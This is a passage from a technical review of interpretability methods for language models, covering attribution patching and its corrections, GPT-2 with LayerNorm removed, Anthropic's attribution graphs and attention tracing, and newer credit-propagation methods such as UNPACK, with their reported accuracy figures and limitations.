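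The argument about downstream curvature is stronger for attention heads, because a head's output enters the stream through a linear map. Any error in its estimate must therefore come from later normalisation, attention or MLP layers. Queries and keys, by contrast, go straight into a softmax, so whether a local repair is enough depends on which activation the researcher patches.

Zhang and Wang compared the methods on 20 prompts in Pythia-410M. For head outputs, the error was 4.4 per cent for the plain estimate, 2.9 per cent for AtP\* and 1.0 per cent with the Hessian correction. This is reasonable evidence for the correction, but weaker evidence against AtP\*. They had to rebuild AtP\* from its description, and they describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose activation function moves into a different region. In Kramár and colleagues' method, GradDrop blocks gradients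 through one layer at a time, regardless of that layer's activations. The comparison also didn't patch queries and keys separately, the case in which AtP\* recomputes the attention weights.

### Gradient methods with different targets

Some gradient methods do not try to estimate the effect of a single patch, so comparing every gradient method with real patches can be misleading. Only some versions of integrated gradients, for example, try to estimate this effect.

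Zhang and Wang tested a version in which one head's activation moves along its path while the other patched activations keep their original values, so the result approaches that head's real effect. But each head needs its own series of runs, so with ten steps and the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, each prompt needs 10,240 backward passes. They estimate that this takes about 25 days per task on one graphics processor.

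The other version, which researchers use to find circuits, moves all the activations together. It needs only about ten passes in total, but it doesn't measure the effect of patching each activation alone. In the example M = ab, going from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradient with respect to a is b. If a moves alone, b stays at 0 and a gets a score of 0, the same as its real patch. If both move together, b rises steadily from 0 to 1, and a's score is the average of b, which is ½. The input b also gets ½, so the scores sum to the total change of 1. The method splits the interaction equally between them, as averaging denoising and noising did.

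The Hessian correction can have the same ambiguity. Zhang and Wang describe saving time by computing one product Hδ for all components together and reading off each component's part. Each part includes that component's interactions with all the others. For M = ab, a and b each get a correction of ½, although patching either one alone has no effect. The five-step correction and single-head integrated gradients had similar errors, which suggests either that these interactions were small in the tests or that the tests treated the heads separately.

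GIM and relevance patching (RelP) change the rules of the backward pass. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) describes GIM as repairing the flow of gradients through softmax and normalisation, and RelP as replacing gradients with other coefficients for passing credit backwards. Both methods are meant to identify circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour, so matching the effect of each single patch matters only if it helps do that.

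Zhang and Wang found that GIM was less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On the names task with GPT-2, its error was 54.71 per cent, compared with 18.07 per cent for plain attribution patching. As they acknowledge, this doesn't show that GIM fails at its own purpose. GIM removes a part of the softmax gradient that reflects self-repair, where attention to other positions makes up for a lost one. Real patches include that compensation, so GIM's estimates should sometimes differ from their results, and removing it may make GIM more useful for finding redundant components.

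In the comparison on 20 prompts, however, GIM had a lower error than the plain estimate, 2.6 per cent against 4.4. That comparison appears to use the median over all components, while the larger comparison covers only the five strongest. GIM may therefore improve many small estimates and worsen a few large ones. Zhang and Wang left RelP out of their comparison because it works at a different level of detail.

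### Correcting estimates with real patches

Zhang, Zheng and Wang measure the error on a small sample of neurons instead of calculating it from derivatives. On a single prompt, the errors of many neurons have the same sign. Their method, Guided-AP, makes real patches to a representative sample of neurons, takes the median error, and adds it to the estimates for the neurons it hasn't tested. It uses the rest of its budget to make real patches to the neurons with the largest estimates.

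In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons in each MLP layer, they made 256 real patches per layer. The remaining error was 17 to 26 per cent lower than when they used the same computing time only to test the largest estimates. The sample had to be representative, because the error rose in eight of nine settings when they instead used the median error of the neurons with the largest estimates.

Zhang and colleagues also tried applying corrections from one set of prompts to another, since the same component tends to have similar errors on prompts of the same task. For average effects on factual prompts, this reduced the error by 75 to 79 per cent in two Qwen models. But on the names task it increased the error by 52 per cent in one of them, Qwen2.5-7B. They attribute the increase to their choice of calibration data, because they had made real patches mainly where the estimates were large.

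The estimate can also work much better in some models than in others. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, tested it in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, two models that generate robot movements from camera images and a written instruction. They altered the instruction, for example by changing "left" to "right" or deleting the whole instruction, and patched the attention block's output at layers in the part of the model that generates the movement. They measured the squared error between the model's prediction and a recorded demonstration.

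The correlation between estimated and real effects was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5, where it was not statistically significant (p = 0.49). The estimate was worst for instructions with a reversed direction. For these instructions, at four layers of π0.5, it was close to zero or slightly positive while the real effect was clearly negative. Leaving them out raised the correlation only to 0.097.

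Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear effects accumulate over the later layers of π0.5, and that reversed directions may push some part of the model past a threshold. Their experiment can't isolate the cause, because the two models differ in several ways, including how the movement layers read the instruction. The squared-error metric is unlikely to explain the difference because they used it for both models, though it would make the estimate inexact even in a perfectly linear model.

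## Experiments on models altered to be more linear

Changing one nonlinear step in a single model and repeating the measurement is a cleaner test than comparing different models. Baroni and colleagues did this by removing the nonlinear part of LayerNorm from all four sizes of GPT-2. Other researchers build a substitute for the MLP layers and hold the remaining nonlinear steps fixed. The altered models are easier to analyse, but findings about them may not hold for the originals.

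### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

Baroni and colleagues replaced the normalisation scale σ with a constant σ̄, its average over the tokens in a training batch, and kept the rest:

altered norm(z) = γ ⊙ (z − μ) / σ̄ + β

This resembles a frozen scale, except that the same number applies to every token in every prompt, and the model has to run using that number.

Making the change everywhere at once broke the model beyond repair, so the researchers changed one normalisation at a time while fine-tuning on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They started with the normalisations before the MLP layers, followed by those that feed the queries and keys, those that feed the values, and finally the one before the unembedding. In GPT-2 Small this meant 37 changes, two or three training steps apart, followed by about 200 further steps. They also penalised variation in σ between tokens. Without this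 penalty, the procedure worked for GPT-2 Small but not for the larger models.

For comparison, they fine-tuned a copy of each model for the same number of steps with LayerNorm left in. The table gives the average loss on The Pile, a mixed collection of text, excluding passages with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned only | LayerNorm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
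| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

Removing LayerNorm raised the loss by 0.03 to 0.10, so the typical probability of the correct token fell by 2.5 to 9 per cent. Some of that increase comes from the fine-tuning. In GPT-2 Large, the loss without LayerNorm is only 0.009 higher than in the fine-tuned copy that kept it. But longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap, so LayerNorm seems to provide a small benefit that the models can't fully replace.

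Without LayerNorm, GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130 on the unfiltered Pile, compared with 2.4 for the original model. Three samples out of 10,000 account for the difference. They contain characters or combinations of characters that the fine-tuning text lacked, such as a tab straight after a line break. The loss on single tokens in these samples reached 5 million and stayed extremely high for the ordinary words that followed.

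The original model can't fail this badly because LayerNorm gives every vector the same length before multiplying by γ, which limits how large the logits can get. With a constant divisor, a stream a thousand times longer than usual produces logits a thousand times larger. Normalisation may therefore have little effect on ordinary text but still prevent such failures on rare inputs.

### The effect on the two estimates

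With the altered models, Baroni and colleagues could measure how much of the error in direct logit attribution (DLA) and attribution patching comes from normalisation. For DLA, they took 1,000 passages of 512 tokens and scored every attention head in GPT-2 Small on the logit of the correct next token. They compared each score with the head's direct effect. The average error, as a share of the average size of the direct effect, was

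- 49.07 per cent in the original model,
- 57.85 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning,
- 0 per cent without LayerNorm.

The last figure, zero, follows from the algebra, since removing a head can't change a constant scale. It is therefore more a confirmation that the code is right than a new finding about the model. The difference between the first two figures may be noise, since their 95 per cent confidence intervals run from about 30 to 66 and from about 39 to 75.

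The 49 per cent figure also applies only to a comparison with a head that writes nothing. Replacing the head's output with its average instead would usually change the scale less and make the error smaller.

Removing LayerNorm, however, made no clear difference to the accuracy of attribution patching. Baroni and colleagues used 480 prompts for the names task and patched the whole residual stream before each block, where the gradient estimate is known to be poor. For each layer, they summed the absolute errors over all positions and compared the model without LayerNorm with the fine-tuned copy. A positive difference would have meant an improvement, but the average over the layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082.

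Normalisation evidently isn't the main source of the error at these sites, which fits Zhang and Wang's view that much of the error arises in the computation after the patch. But normalisation can still cause error elsewhere. After the last block, only normalisation and the linear unembedding remain, so a gradient estimate there would be exact without LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues patched before the blocks, so at least one attention layer and one MLP layer always followed, and the nonlinear steps in those layers were enough to make the estimate inaccurate. Fine-tuning may also have made some of those steps more nonlinear to compensate for the missing normalisation, which could have cancelled out a real improvement.

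### Differences from the original GPT-2

The models without LayerNorm are overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints 0.0019 for the first gap, but its confidence interval is 0.018 to 0.020.) The confidence neurons no longer had any effect, but they kept their large output vectors, so an analyst who looked only at the weights would conclude that they still worked. Baroni and colleagues doubt that losing these neurons explains all of the overconfidence, because the increase is so large.

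The models without LayerNorm also process the first token of a text differently. In the GPT-2 Medium versions with LayerNorm, an attention layer near the start lengthens that token's stream vector from about 500 to 3,600, close to ten times the length at other positions. Without LayerNorm, the length stays between about 300 and 500. Many heads use the first token as an "attention sink", which receives attention that isn't useful elsewhere. The share of heads that gave it at least 30 per cent of their attention fell from 55.3 to 45.3 per cent when LayerNorm was removed.

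The experiment is strong evidence that a model of GPT-2's size can predict text well without an input-dependent scale. It is weaker evidence about what the original model does with its scale, since the original uses it to regulate confidence and stops working without it unless retrained. Baroni and colleagues suggest caution in using their models as stand-ins for the originals. A researcher who finds a circuit in one of the altered models would need to repeat the key patches in the original GPT-2. It is also uncertain whether the method works on recent, much larger models, as the largest model tested has 1.5 billion parameters and the bigger sizes already needed a lot of tuning.

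### Replacing the MLP layers

Removing LayerNorm leaves the MLP activation functions in place, and path expansion stops at these. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) got past them in *Circuit Tracing* by building a "replacement model". They worked with an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models.

They replace the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a large collection of units called features. Each feature takes the dot product of its read vector with the residual stream at one layer. The feature's activity equals this dot product if it exceeds a threshold, and is zero otherwise. An active feature adds a multiple of a write vector to the MLP output at its own layer and at every later layer, with a separate write vector for each layer. Training pushes the features to reproduce the outputs of the original MLPs while keeping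 most features inactive. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token.

Because so few features are active, a person can often work out what one responds to by reading the passages that activate it. One feature might respond to the word "digital", and another to places where the next word should name a sport.

The transcoder alone doesn't make the model linear. To study a prompt, Ameisen and colleagues also fix every attention pattern and normalisation scale at its value from the original run. Then they add error terms, constant vectors equal to the difference between the original MLPs' output and the features' output. On that prompt, the altered model has exactly the same activations and logits as the original. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is no evidence that the features are right.

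Once the attention patterns and normalization scales are fixed, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold, so the effect of one feature on the input to another is linear. The same would be true of ordinary neurons, and Ameisen and colleagues say that researchers can build useful graphs from neurons too. Graphs built from features have fewer units, and those units are easier to interpret.

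### Calculating one edge

An attribution graph shows these effects for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the error terms and the likely next tokens, and each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. To illustrate the calculation, suppose that in "The keys to the cabinet" a feature for plural nouns has an activity of 2 at "keys", a later feature at "cabinet" promotes plural verbs, and one head connects them.

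1. The first feature's write vector is (3, 0), so it adds 2 × (3, 0) = (6, 0) to the stream at "keys".
2. The head reads this through normalisation with a frozen scale of 2, which gives (3, 0).
3. The head's frozen attention weight on "keys" is 0.8, and its value and output matrices move the first coordinate to the second. It writes (0, 2.4) at "cabinet".
4. The later feature reads this through a frozen scale of 1.5, which gives (0, 1.6). The dot product with its read vector, (1, 2.5), is 4.

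The edge therefore has a weight of 4. If other heads or chains of heads also carry the signal, their results are added to this weight. A feature that writes to several layers has a term for each. Apart from fixed offsets, the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input before the threshold. A program finds all these edges with one backward pass that treats the nonlinear steps as constants.

If we doubled the first feature's activity, the graph would predict a contribution of 8. In the real model, a longer vector at "keys" would also raise the scale there. If the scale rose from 2 to 3, the contribution would be about 5.3, and the head might also attend differently. The graph describes the original run exactly, but it only predicts what would happen in a different run.

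Linear reading also limits what a single feature can detect. Suppose heads have copied two digits to the same position, and a feature there should respond whenever they add up to 5. With the scale fixed, its input is one number for the first digit plus another for the second, so

input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

If the feature responds to both pairs on the left, it must also respond to at least one pair on the right, even though those pairs add up to 4 and 6. A model therefore needs an intermediate step. When Claude 3.5 Haiku calculated 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found features for particular combinations, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. These fed into later features that produced a sum ending in 5, while a separate path estimated the size of the answer.

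### How closely the replacement matches

Without error terms or frozen patterns, the 18-layer model with its largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. Even so, the features clearly miss part of what the MLPs do, and the error terms supply the rest. An error term has no incoming edges, so tracing stops there. When someone asked Haiku for malware in deliberately garbled spelling, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms, and the graph couldn't show why the model refused.

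Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the original models use the mechanisms in the graphs by changing features in those models and comparing the results with the graphs' predictions. In the addition example, they reversed the sign of the features for the final digit 6. The answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9, while the path for the rough size stayed mostly intact. But reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that the same logic would predict. The results therefore support the broad division into two paths more strongly than they support the predicted arithmetic.

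Across many pairs of features, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature on the second. A stricter test made the same change in the original model and in the frozen replacement, then compared their responses. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was about 0.4. The mismatch grew over further layers, and the responses diverged much more in size than in direction.

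Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation scales cause the mismatch in size. This is compatible with the finding that removing LayerNorm didn't help attribution patching, because an attribution patching gradient normally includes the scale's first-order response, which freezing removes.

Another limitation of the perturbation experiments for individual prompts is that they kept the attention patterns at their original values, so they couldn't show whether a feature also matters because it changes where heads attend. According to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have since worked together to replicate and extend the method. That makes it less likely that the graphs depend on one laboratory's models, but a replication that also kept the attention patterns fixed would have the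 same limitation.

### Why a head attends where it does

The gap matters most when the main thing to explain is why the heads attend to a particular position. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the prediction, but like path expansion with induction heads, it doesn't show why the heads attended to "Sally" rather than another word. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts of this kind.

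Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to attention scores. A score splits into one term for every pair of features, just as it does for pairs of head outputs:

score = sum over i and j of fᵢ gⱼ (uᵢᵀ QᵀK vⱼ)

Here fᵢ and uᵢ are the activity and vector of a feature at the position that attends, and gⱼ and vⱼ are those of a feature at the position it may attend to. The full expression also has terms for offsets and for whatever the features don't capture.

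For "Aunt Sally", the important heads attended both to names and, more specifically, to names of aunts and uncles. An earlier group of heads had copied the information that the previous word was "Aunt" to the position of "Sally" by matching first names with titles. So the mechanism depends on the meaning of the words as well as their order. When Kamath and colleagues weakened the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the attention scores of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted other typical names for aunts.

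They had to change between 3 and 10 per cent of all heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads normally compensate for the ones that stop attending, as in the Hydra effect. If so, freezing attention also hides this self-repair.

The method showed why Haiku chose a particular option in a multiple-choice prompt, which the earlier graphs had not. Asked when the Second World War ended, Haiku picked option B, but the original graph showed only that it had copied the letter "B". The attention scores showed that the heads favoured positions with a "correct answer" feature, which was active around "1945". Adding this feature to a wrong option and weakening it at the right one changed Haiku's answer.

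A position's attention weight still depends on the scores of the other positions as well as its own. If a position has a score of 3 and the only other position has a score of 0, the first gets 95 per cent of the attention. If the other position has a score of 6, the first gets 5 per cent. The terms for each position are exact, but we have to compare positions by hand to see why one got more attention than another.

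Kamath and colleagues also gave up some linearity. The number of chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. To avoid this, they used sparse autoencoders to find features in the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. Those edges pass through an MLP layer instead of stopping at it, so the effects through the MLP are no longer linear.

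### One graph for all components

UNPACK, the method that Chen and colleagues proposed in May 2026, traces credit through recorded attention patterns and neuron activities. Unlike an attribution graph, it needs no trained features, and it includes attention scores from the start. It treats heads and MLP layers as having the same general form:

output = φ(S) U

For a head, S holds the attention scores, φ is softmax and U holds the value vectors. For an MLP, S holds the neurons' inputs, φ is the activation function and U holds the neurons' output vectors. UNPACK records the weights φ(S) in one run. It then starts from the DLA scores and passes credit backwards, first to the positions or neurons that supplied the output, then to the earlier components that produced their scores and values.

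This is linear in a weaker sense than an attribution graph is. If the weights φ(S) stayed fixed, changing a score would have no effect, so no score should get credit. UNPACK still credits each score, and divides that credit among earlier components in proportion to what each added to the score. For the ReLU neuron that produces 0.5 only when both of its inputs are present, UNPACK ignores the offset and assigns 0.25 to each input, but removing either would lower the output by the full 0.5.

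The proportional rule also needs a correction when contributions nearly cancel. If two components add 3 and −2.9 to a neuron's input, their shares of the total of 0.1 are 30 and −29, and repeating such a step would make the numbers grow rapidly. UNPACK therefore keeps the divisor at or above 80 per cent of the sum of the absolute values, here 4.72. The shares become about 0.64 and −0.61, so nearly all the credit that reached the neuron disappears. The correction applies whenever the smaller side makes up more than a tenth of the absolute total, which is probably common. For heads, the method also divides credit equally between queries, keys and values. Chen and colleagues say at one point that their scores follow from two assumptions about the architecture alone, but these rules are additional choices. They report that the results were stable when they varied these choices.

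The test results are still encouraging. The method predicted the damage from cutting connections and recovered much of the circuit for the names task in GPT-2 Small. The S-inhibition heads appeared in every trace back from the name movers' queries, with a median rank of 1, but in only 48 per cent of traces back from the keys, with a median rank of 10. This agrees with the path patching experiments. The known connections into the S-inhibition heads' values and the induction heads' keys also ranked near the top.

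These rankings left out the first layer, whose components received high credit on almost any prompt. To separate such components from those that matter for the task, Chen and colleagues ran control prompts that used three different names instead of repeating one. Components from the known circuit in layers 2 to 6 then appeared in the traces 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while those in the first layer appeared about as often as before. An analyst therefore still needs a matched prompt to interpret the credit, although the calculation doesn't use one. Chen and colleagues present their method as a complement to interventions, because a component can contribute a lot to a run without being necessary for its result.

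*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) follows a similar plan with a different rule for the nonlinear steps. The method sends the target token's unembedding vector backwards through the frozen model to get an equivalent direction at every earlier layer. An input token's score is the dot product of its embedding with the corresponding direction. For a neuron's gate, the method replaces the activation function with the ratio of its output to its input, which is the slope of the line from zero to the recorded point. Attribution patching would instead use the slope of the curve at that point. The method approximates softmax to first order, so the scores no longer add up exactly to the logit.

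Both papers test their scores for input tokens by replacing embeddings with zeros and measuring the probability of the right answer. A good method should identify which tokens greatly lower that probability when removed and which have little effect. On 300 passages with GPT-2 Small, UNPACK scored 0.085, an older method called Information Flow Routes scored 0.084, and a random ranking scored about zero. On factual prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Jantsch and colleagues' method scored 28.1 and the next best method scored 19.6. Information Flow Routes scored −4.3, worse than a random ranking, which scored 8.6.

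The same older method was almost the best in one test and worse than chance in the other. The models, texts and scoring details all differed, so we can't tell which of them changed the result. A narrow lead such as UNPACK's is therefore weak evidence that its rule for dividing credit is better. Zeroed embeddings are also unlike anything the models saw in training, so these tests share the main weakness of zero ablation.
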